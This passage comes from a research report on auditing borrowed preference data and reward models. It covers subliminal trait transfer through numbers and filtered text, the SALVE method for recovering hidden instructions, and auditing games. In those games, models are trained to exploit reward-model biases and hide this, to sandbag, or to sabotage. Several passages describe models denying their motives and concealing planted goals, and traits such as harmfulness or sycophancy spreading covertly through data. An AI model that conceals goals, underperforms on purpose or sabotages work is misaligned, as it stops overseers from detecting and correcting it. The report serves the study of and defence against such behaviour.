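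Dataset makers could record more of the reasoning behind each label. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) have a language model classify predefined attributes of the prompt and answers, then apply fixed rules to those classifications to produce the label. Anyone can recompute the label from the recorded classifications, though the model may have classified an attribute wrongly.

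Averages can also hide disagreement. Community Alignment's labellers generally favoured answers that recommended traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority (+17 points), but the strength of this preference varied by country. A model trained on the pooled labels learns a blend that may not suit any of those countries well.

Unlike Bhalla and colleagues, Movva and colleagues did not check their findings against a policy trained on the data. All of these methods look for differences that someone could see by reading the answers, but training data can also change traits that no single example reveals.

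## Preference data that changes traits it never mentions

Training data can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody would guess from reading the data. The clearest demonstration used lists of numbers, and later work produced similar effects with ordinary preference pairs. Researchers have since begun building tests that search a whole dataset for such effects at once.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

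In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, even though its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the data was code or written-out reasoning. A misaligned teacher passed on its tendency to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

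Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models asked to classify the data did not reliably detect them either.

The effect usually failed when teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

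Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small difference Δ. To a first approximation, their outputs on any input differ by JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that shrinks the squared gap between the outputs changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ, which is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction, is a positive multiple of |JΔ|² and so cannot be negative. The step therefore does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was. The argument does not cover two models with different starting weights, because the difference between their weights is not small.

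The theorem doesn't fully explain the owl result, because the teacher was instructed to love owls rather than given different weights, and the student saw only the numbers the teacher happened to write. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that the effect would be expected if the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but is harder to explain when the student learns from sampled text. One proposed explanation is token entanglement. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* argues that a model has too little room to keep all its tokens separate, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, which can include numbers.

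Work on preference data makes it less certain that models with different bases are safe from each other's hidden traits. If these traits passed only between models with the same base, most of the borrowing in the earlier cases would be fairly safe. For example, the Allen Institute pretrained Olmo 3 itself, so Qwen's answers would probably pass few hidden traits to it.

### Many weak correlations in ordinary pairs

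In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produced hidden effects by selecting from existing preference pairs, without having a teacher write anything. They chose a subset that agreed slightly with an instruction, such as one to answer only in Spanish. Models trained on the subset then tended to behave as if they had received the instruction.

In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the researchers, describes three sets of experiments on Tülu 2.5, a collection of preference data from the Allen Institute. To test whether models would become fond of an animal, the team removed every pair that mentioned it. One trained model still warned a user planning a household budget about "the elephant in the bushes". To test for a change of language, the team kept only English pairs, and the models still began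 to answer in the target language. Training on a subset that agreed with an evil ruler persona led to more misaligned answers. The team measured the animal and language effects using 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge questions. A single model chose the pairs, but the effects also appeared in models from other families trained on them.

The explanation starts from a regularity in how instructions affect language models. For an instruction s, a prompt x and an answer y,

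log P(y | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, y)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that represents the instruction, ψ(x, y) is a list of the same length that represents the prompt and answer, and the dot is an inner product. Lists of about 10,000 numbers capture most of the structure, which is very few given how many instructions and answers are possible. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes on Shetty's lecture, reports that earlier experiments found this regularity in a range of modern models. The regularity emerges during pretraining.

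Subtracting the same model's log-probability without any instruction gives

log P(y | x, s) − log P(y | x) ≈ v · ψ(x, y)

where v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction) is the direction in which the instruction pushes the model. For a preference pair, what matters is v · (ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻)). If this is positive, the instruction would make the model favour the chosen answer more than it already does. For most pairs the value is small, since their subject has nothing to do with the instruction, but it is rarely exactly zero.

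In the invented example below, the instruction is to love owls. "Other differences" stands for one of the many ways two answers can differ, such as formality.

| Subject of the pair | Agreement with "love owls" | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Household budgets | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Cooking rice | 0.03 | −0.7 |
| Train travel | 0.01 | −0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.08 | 0.0 |

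In each row, the other differences are at least ten times as large as the agreement with the instruction, so someone reading the pair would notice only them. But across the dataset these differences mostly cancel out, while the small agreements add up. Over 25,000 pairs, an average agreement of 0.02 adds up to 500 in the owl direction. Other differences of about 0.6, with random signs, would typically add up to only about 95, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of pairs. In an unselected dataset, the small agreements would also have random signs and would typically add up to about 3.

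Real pairs differ consistently in some visible ways, such as how helpful the answers are, and those differences also add up. The dataset's makers intended these effects, and the hidden effect occurs in addition to them.

Syla and Li also work from the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(no instruction) and barely changes ψ, which different models roughly share. Under similar assumptions, Shetty gives an informal theorem that, after DPO on the selected pairs, the student's preferences between the paired answers correlate with those of the original model under the instruction. The theorem does not guarantee that the student fully copies the behaviour.

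A shared ψ would explain why the effect crosses model families. But the same theory covers number sequences, so it is harder to explain why most of them don't carry the effect across families. Perhaps models represent ordinary language in much more similar ways than they represent arbitrary numbers. Syla and Li also suggest that these experiments bring out tendencies a model already has rather than teach it new information. That fits the examples, since any chatbot can already discuss elephants and write some Spanish.

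Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their subsets to produce an effect, so their results do not show how often such effects occur in ordinary datasets. Anyone who controls which pairs enter a dataset could exploit the effect. It could also arise by accident when a dataset is filtered, because filtering also selects pairs. For example, Skywork kept the pairs that ArmoRM scored highly, so any slight but consistent bias in ArmoRM's scores could have accumulated in the same way, although Aden-Ali and colleagues did not test quality filters.

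### How SALVE searches for an instruction

Many audits read preference pairs one at a time, which will not reveal an effect that appears only when the pairs are combined. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces a method called SALVE that uses the whole dataset. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, SALVE keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a written instruction that makes the model predict the data well. An auditor can then read the instruction.

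For data that a teacher wrote under an instruction s*, the quantity to minimise is

loss(s) = average of −log P(y | x, s)

With unlimited data, this equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the model's answers under s* and its answers under s. The divergence is smallest when s = s*, so no instruction fits the data better than the true one. Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, no other instruction fits equally well. There are too many possible instructions to try them all, so SALVE searches for a good approximation in three steps.

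1. It learns a soft prompt, a set of 128 lists of numbers that takes the place of the instruction's words inside the model. Gradient descent can adjust these numbers smoothly, which it cannot do with words.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its instruction. The model tries to put the soft prompt into words, but often produces something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant".
3. It therefore builds the wording one sentence at a time. In each round the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four drafts. SALVE tries all 64 results as written instructions, measures the loss on 256 training examples and keeps the best four. After at most 12 rounds, it returns the draft with the lowest loss, including unfinished ones.

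Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 sequences for each of four animals and five runs per animal. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. One instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

| Instruction given to Qwen | Loss on the number data | How often Qwen names the animal |
|---|---|---|
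| None | 0.523 | 4% |
| The teacher's original | 0.410 | 98% |
| Recovered by SALVE (average) | 0.437 | 88% |

SALVE closed about three-quarters of the gap between the loss with no instruction and the loss with the true one. None of the seven other search methods named the animal in 20 runs each. One method had GPT-5.4-mini propose instructions after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts, and it produced descriptions such as a strict solver of number puzzles. Others lowered the loss with gibberish, so a low loss alone does not show that an instruction is informative.

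SALVE succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, and so did a version that generated many complete instructions and kept the best one, so the sentence-by-sentence search did not explain the result here. LARGO, an earlier method that also learns a soft prompt and asks the model to put it into words, succeeded in 17.

SALVE also worked when the researchers replaced part of the data with numbers that carried no preference. The animal's name began to appear in the recovered instructions at about the same concentration of preference-carrying data at which students began to acquire the preference. This is useful to an auditor because the method found the trait roughly whenever the data contained enough of it to affect the students.

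### Results on preference pairs

Hu and colleagues selected preference pairs using the DPO loss, with the instructed model as the policy and the same model without the instruction as the reference model. They built two subsets of 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 in Tülu 2.5. One subset matched an instruction to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter users and always agree with them, and the other matched an instruction to harm people. Training students from several model families on these subsets with DPO strengthened the intended trait compared with both the original models and students trained on 25,000 random pairs.

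They then ran SALVE three times with each of five models. To score a recovered instruction, they had Claude Sonnet 5 read it and predict five behaviours that training on the data might cause. A separate call to Claude checked whether any prediction matched the true trait. The score is the share of ten such attempts that produced a match. The model making the predictions was not told which trait to look for, so the test is a reasonable imitation of a real audit.

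The average score was 0.74 for the harmful subset and 0.62 for the sycophantic one. The table gives the individual runs for sycophancy.

| Model used for the search | Sycophantic subset | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.0, 0.0, 0.9 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Rnj-1 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
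| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

OLMo 2 1B had chosen the pairs, so the other four rows show that an auditor does not need to know which model shaped a dataset. One run is not enough, though, because five of the 15 runs on the sycophantic subset scored 0.1 or less. One of those recovered an instruction to be mean, which is nearly the opposite of the actual instruction. Every model scored at least 0.8 in one of its three runs.

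The 0.4 among the random pairs came from a run that recovered no text. Given an empty instruction, Claude still listed sycophancy among its five guesses in four attempts out of ten, presumably because it is a common fault in chatbots. A moderate score for sycophancy is therefore weak evidence. None of the random runs scored above zero for the harmful trait, so the result for the harmful subset is more convincing. SALVE also clearly beat LARGO there, where LARGO's best setting averaged 0.42. On the sycophantic subset, LARGO's best setting reached 0.70, slightly above SALVE, but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

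### What SALVE could miss

SALVE assumes that a short written instruction can describe the effect. This was true in both main experiments because an instruction had shaped the data. When Hu and colleagues instead gave teachers a preference for an animal by adding a direction to their internal activity, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, the search included a draft that named the animal but selected one that fitted the data better. For other effects that are hard to put into words, the search may likewise select a duller description.

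This would be a serious limitation for a borrowed dataset that mainly teaches helpfulness and only slightly shifts political opinions, because the recovered instruction would probably describe the helpfulness. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting a dataset into parts and finding an instruction for each, which might reveal weaker effects. They studied only datasets built to contain a hidden effect, so the method's performance on ordinary datasets is unknown.

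The model doing the search can also add its own material. On random Tülu 2.5 pairs, two of the three runs with Olmo 3 7B recovered instructions beginning "You are DeepSeek R1". Tülu 2.5 dates from 2024 and R1 from 2025, so the name cannot have come from the pairs. It probably came from Olmo, since DeepSeek R1 wrote some of the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 family. An auditor who took the instructions literally would have attributed this trace of R1 to the preference data instead of to Olmo.

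Safety training may also interfere with the search. In a separate experiment on harmful examples written in cipher, Google's Gemma 4 often recovered statements about refusing harm instead of the expected harmful instructions. A model trained to avoid a political subject might similarly fail to describe a political lean. Running the search with models from different countries would be a sensible precaution.

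The feature-based methods of Movva and colleagues cannot find hidden effects of this kind, but unlike SALVE, they measure how common each visible difference is. In the number experiments, a run of SALVE took about an hour and a half on one data-centre processor, so an auditor could feasibly use both.

### Why the effect depends on training

Some early studies found subliminal learning and others did not. Nief and colleagues concluded in 2026 that it was an artifact of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. In their experiments, the effect first rose and then fell as they increased the rank, which sets how many independent directions of change each weight matrix gets. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights.

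Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the rise and fall to using one learning rate, or step size, for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

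However, full training also gave students a strong preference when the data contained 500,000 different sequences. At high ranks, repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was much less effective than using 25,800 different ones twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints on training and varied data both favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the data than memorising thousands of sequences.

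The percentages Feng and colleagues report are close to a worst case, because they chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer among those that left the student coherent. A developer would more likely choose the learning rate that gives the best predictions on held-out data. When the researchers did that, the preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank, but those for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks.

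Students trained on preference pairs chosen to agree with a love of owls again picked up more of the trait with small adapters than with full training, wherever it transferred at all. The trend across adapter ranks was weaker than with numbers, and other tests on such pairs have found that the effect grows with rank, so the role of rank remains unsettled. The effect of β was clearer: the students barely acquired the preference at β = 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. This is surprising because a larger β weakens the influence of any given reward in the ideal formula. Real training on a limited set of pairs can evidently behave differently, so a strong KL penalty (a large β) may not keep hidden traits out.

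Hu and colleagues found that Llama students trained on number sequences in the standard way barely changed, although SALVE could recover the preferred animal from the same data. The preference appeared when they added 16 random tokens or emoji to the students' instruction, or when they trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. A dataset that shows no hidden effect in one training run could still produce one under another developer's settings.

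Traits can also pass between model families, though less often than within one. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen2.5 7B model with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same data did so 57–80% of the time.

### Political sentiment in filtered text

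Ordinary prose carries traits between model families more easily. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, known as phantom transfer. A teacher model that favoured a target, such as Ronald Reagan, the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answered everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Word filters and a model judge then removed answers that referred to the target. The judge had been told the target and instructed to flag even subtle signs. Students trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target, including students from other model families.

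Models sometimes come to favour something related to the target instead of the target itself. In trials of this kind, models trained on text from a teacher that favoured Stalin often came to prefer Lenin, a change that an audit limited to questions about Stalin would have missed. Similarly, some pro-Catholic text produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy.

In Feng and colleagues' own runs with Gemma 3 4B, students with low-rank adapters named Catholicism in just over half of their answers to questions about their favourites, compared with 14% after full training. The researchers then found that about one in 200 of the answers that had passed the filters contained a word that hints at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" or "reverence". In a sample, a second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of the answers with such words but only 2% of the others. When the researchers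 regenerated the data and filtered it with Gemini, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often, and the reduction was larger at rank 256.

So at least part of this effect comes from meaning that a careful enough reader could detect. That makes it less mysterious than the effect in the owl experiment and easier to defend against, although much of it remained even with the better filter.

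This suggests that a developer who trains on a Chinese model's answers might pass on a political attitude even after screening both the prompts and the answers for politics. The experiment probably overstates the danger, because its teacher was explicitly told to favour the target, whereas Qwen answers a question about cooking without any instruction about Beijing. A preference in one component also doesn't always reach the finished model, as Starling's opinions about countries did not. A closer test would train Llama on Qwen's answers to everyday requests, produced without any added instruction and filtered for politics, and compare Llama's answers to political questions before and after training.

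## An experiment in finding a model that exploits its reward model's biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit biases attributed to reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

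### Fifty-two invented quirks

Marks and colleagues made up 52 quirks and attributed them to reward models. One is that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Another is that they give higher scores to Python code with variable names like "userName", although Python programmers normally write "user_name". Most of the known examples are silly, but a dangerous one is that reward models supposedly give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

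The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the quirks as the findings of a University of Oxford study. (The study is fictional and unrelated to the real Oxford work on "love" and "freedom".) They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit the quirks, except for five that they held out. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

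In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published it with its training data. They count 46 trained quirks and five held-out ones. The remaining quirk appears to be the one the last stage was based on, which is a very low score for any answer admitting that flaws in preference training might affect a model's behaviour.

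The replication used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The model wrote six answers to each prompt, four of them under instructions to maximise a reward model's score. A classifier listed the quirks each answer could have shown and the quirks it did show, and the "reward model" was only a count of the planted quirks on both lists. For example, an answer with a recipe, some figures and some Python code might add chocolate and needless decimal places but name its variables normally, which would earn 2 points. The two highest-scoring answers became the chosen ones and the two lowest-scoring the rejected ones.

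### A general goal or a list of habits

A model trained to put chocolate in recipes may have learned only to do that, or it may have learned the broader goal of doing whatever reward models are supposed to like. Marks and colleagues tested for the broader goal using the held-out quirks, which the model had seen described in the documents but had never been rewarded for exploiting. They found that it exploited those too.

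In the replication, DPO also increased the use of both trained and held-out quirks. Fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone increased the trained quirks but made the held-out ones rarer. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some answers in which the model could have used a held-out quirk but didn't. A model that imitates those answers learns not to use the quirk. In DPO, the chosen and rejected answers usually both lack the quirk, so its absence cancels out, much as traits shared by the two Qwen models should cancel out in Olmo 3's preference pairs.

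A harder test used preferences that appeared nowhere in training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour something such as bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. For comparison, the researchers attributed the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. During training, the extra weight that Anthropic's model gave to a preference when it was attributed to reward models grew by 11 percentage points. In the Llama replication, the increase was small and could be noise. The evidence for a general goal is therefore better for Anthropic's model than for the Llama replication, which is the one outside researchers can study.

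### What the four teams could see

The teams did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or what its goal was. They had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts.

Searching the training data was powerful because the synthetic documents describe both the quirk and its supposed cause. An auditor who had noticed chocolate in a curry recipe could search for "chocolate" and find a document explaining that reward models like it.

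Interviews revealed the quirks more readily than the reason for them. In the replication, a user asked the model why it had given a probability as both a percentage and odds. Before the concealment training, the model attributed this to reward model biases and mentioned the Oxford study. Afterwards, it said that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities.

Auditors can try to get around such denials by having the model write as someone other than the assistant. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward model biases. When they had it complete a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely, 11.4% did. At that rate, an auditor who draws 20 samples has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one revealing sample. Neither technique can be used in an ordinary chat window, however, and Sheshadri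 and colleagues found that both failed on the Llama copy after its concealment training.

Interpretability tools let the auditors look for the goal without relying on the model's answers. The original audit used sparse autoencoders trained partly on the synthetic documents. The replication used a standard one and found a feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals or recommended a film. The same feature was active on the documents about reward model biases, which suggests that the model represented these unrelated habits as having something in common. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and a blind auditor might have passed over the feature because it also responded to chemistry and technology.

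### How much access mattered

One team's failure is weak evidence that access to the weights and data mattered. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The other three teams had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which mattered more.

Anthropic later repeated the game many times with an auditing agent, a language model that investigates another model on its own, and described the results in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools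 and the data search were both key to its success. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

A developer who trains a policy with a downloaded reward model has better access than the losing team did. The developer has the policy's weights and can score any answer with the reward model, but often lacks the reward model's training data, as with Skywork-Reward-V2. A customer who uses the finished chatbot through an ordinary interface has the same access as the losing team.

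### Differences from a borrowed reward model

The training data in Anthropic's game was unusually informative because it included documents that explained the reward model's biases. Published reward models don't come with such documents. If a real preference dataset favored chocolate, an auditor searching it would find only pairs of recipes in which the one with chocolate was usually preferred, and would have to notice the pattern.

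The hidden goal was artificial too. A policy trained with a biased reward model can learn each rewarded habit without learning anything about reward models. There may then be no single goal that explains the habits, in which case an auditor would have to find them one at a time. But an ordinary reward model gives a policy little incentive to conceal its habits, whereas Anthropic's model was trained to conceal them.

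The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and they had no harmless models to tell it apart from. The UK AI Security Institute included harmless models in an auditing game about models that deliberately do badly on tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that the auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five after they could also train the models. Guessing would have got two or three right. In the first round, the auditors flagged all three harmless models even though they had access to the models' internal activity.

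Anthropic's auditors did better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this was lost when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A mild bias picked up from a reward model would be even easier to miss in an average score.

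### AuditBench

The original game had one model with one hidden goal, so a tool might succeed by luck. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then trained the models not to confess.

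The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made 16 attempts per model for each tool and could not search the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if at least one was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Answers only | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Weights | 22.3% |
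| Supplying the first words of the answer | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Control over the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | Control over the prompt format | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

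In this benchmark, access to the weights helped less than control over the format of the prompt, though tools that read internal activity did help with some models. For one group of models taught from documents, the agent identified opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 when it supplied the first words of the answer. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger agent might get more out of every tool.

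The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time with models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training. With the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Preference pairs are examples of answers, so they resemble demonstrations more than documents. Anthropic's original game, in which documents explained the quirks, may therefore make audits of borrowed components look easier than they are.

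### Training a model to report what it has learned

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of a base model, gave each a known behaviour, and trained one small set of added weights to make every copy describe its behaviour. An auditor can attach the same weights to any model fine-tuned from that base and ask it what it has learned.

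On AuditBench this raised the agent's success rate to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0%, so the lead may be only about a point. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) later improved the training method, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 points.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the method on the Llama copy of Anthropic's model. With the added weights, the model's responses acknowledged 16 of the 52 quirks, compared with two without them, but never mentioned trying to please reward models. A developer could learn from an audit of this kind which habits to correct without learning that they came from the reward model.

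The method requires the policy's weights and many specially trained copies of its base model. Developers who start from Llama or Qwen could share the work of training these copies, since one set of added weights works for every model built on the same base.

### Planting a quirk in real preference data

A model would pick up a quirk from a borrowed dataset as part of its ordinary preference training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They altered part of the original preference dataset and repeated the DPO stage to produce models that favoured Italian food, brought up submarines in military conversations or believed false facts about baking cakes. They also trained the same quirks into finished models by the usual methods, and adjusted the training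 so that all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

The main detection tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time, averaged over all the directly trained models, and 10.8% of the time for models that had acquired the quirk during the real preference stage.

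The researchers then trained models from a different family to imitate the ones with quirks, as a developer does when it fine-tunes on another company's answers. The oracle's success rate was 16.3% for the imitating models, and only 5.6% when the model they imitated had learned its quirk through DPO. Both of the usual ways outside preferences enter a model produced quirks that were harder to find than those in most test models.

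The models were very small and their quirks harmless, and one other tool found the bias toward Italian food fairly easily in the model with altered preference data. But other work supports the general warning. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that test models trained with DPO stay closer to the original model than those trained by imitation, and that the training method affects what an audit can recover. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones.

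### Behaviour that nobody planted

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested their method on natural behaviour as well. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random fraction p of the weights available for training. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training to show it openly. The measure is

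recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, although the researchers' ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. With p = 5%, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on.

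An auditor using this method must suspect a particular behaviour but need not know which prompts trigger it. The method could therefore suit a search for political lean in a model trained on Chinese answers. An unrelated behaviour and a model trained without those answers could serve as controls. Kane and colleagues have not tried the method in a realistic audit, where nobody tells the auditor in advance which behaviour to test.

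None of these follow-ups audits a policy trained with a real reward model from another developer. *One Bias After Another* measured biases directly in existing reward models, so it did not test whether an auditor could find those biases in a policy trained with one of the models.

The closest natural case involves OpenAI's own reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others.

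OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. The model also came to use the words more often without the Nerdy setting, where that reward had never applied. OpenAI thinks later training may have spread the habit by reusing answers that contained the words.

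A developer that trained a policy with a borrowed reward model could make the same comparison using only the policy's training answers and the reward model's scores. The developer would not need the data behind the reward model, which Anthropic's winning teams had in their game. But OpenAI began its investigation because users had complained and a researcher had noticed the goblins. OpenAI had full access to its own training and still took months to find the cause, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training with the same habit.

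## What disclosure rules ask and what an audit would need

OpenAI could trace its goblins because it had its own training records. Outsiders depend on what a developer discloses, and none of the main disclosure rules in the European Union and the United States has a field for reward models. The rules cover preference data better, but developers can often describe it in a sentence or two of general terms.

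| Rule | Does it cover preference data? | Must the developer name the model that wrote it? | Who sees the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Yes | Only if the developer made or commissioned the data | The public |
| EU Code of Practice form (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Regulators, on request |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes | No | The public |
| US procurement memorandum M-26-04 | Not specifically | No | The agency buying the model |

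### The European Union's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including an open model, must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies must use. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators have been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

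The summary covers all training data, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". How much a company must reveal depends on where the data came from. If the company generated the data itself, or had someone else do so, it must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used. The Allen Institute would therefore have to name Qwen3 in a summary for Olmo 3.

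Free public datasets belong in a different part of the form, even if a language model wrote all of the data. There, companies must name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used in training. If a model's training data includes 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens. A preference dataset of 250,000 pairs, at 2,000 tokens per pair, has 0.5 billion tokens, or 1/300 of the threshold, so a general description is enough. A developer who downloads Qwen's answers as a public dataset of this size therefore does not have to name Qwen, although they would if they had asked Qwen for the same answers themselves.

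The template does not make clear whether companies must disclose reward models. It gives "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" as an example of what to report, which suggests that a model supplying the feedback counts. But the field is for models that generate synthetic data, and a reward model's score may not be synthetic data. Even if it is, a model that outputs a single number is probably not a general-purpose model, so the company could describe it without naming it. The template also excludes models used "to clean or enrich data". That seems to exempt reward models used as filters, although filtering is the most direct way for their preferences to reach the model being trained.

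For human labels, a narrative description is enough. The company need not publish the labelling instructions or state which country the labellers live in.

A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model, for example on UltraFeedback, would normally not have to publish a summary. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. OpenAI's training of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. If a company does have to publish a summary, the summary covers only the data the company added, so a preference dataset would easily exceed the 3% threshold.

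### The Code of Practice form

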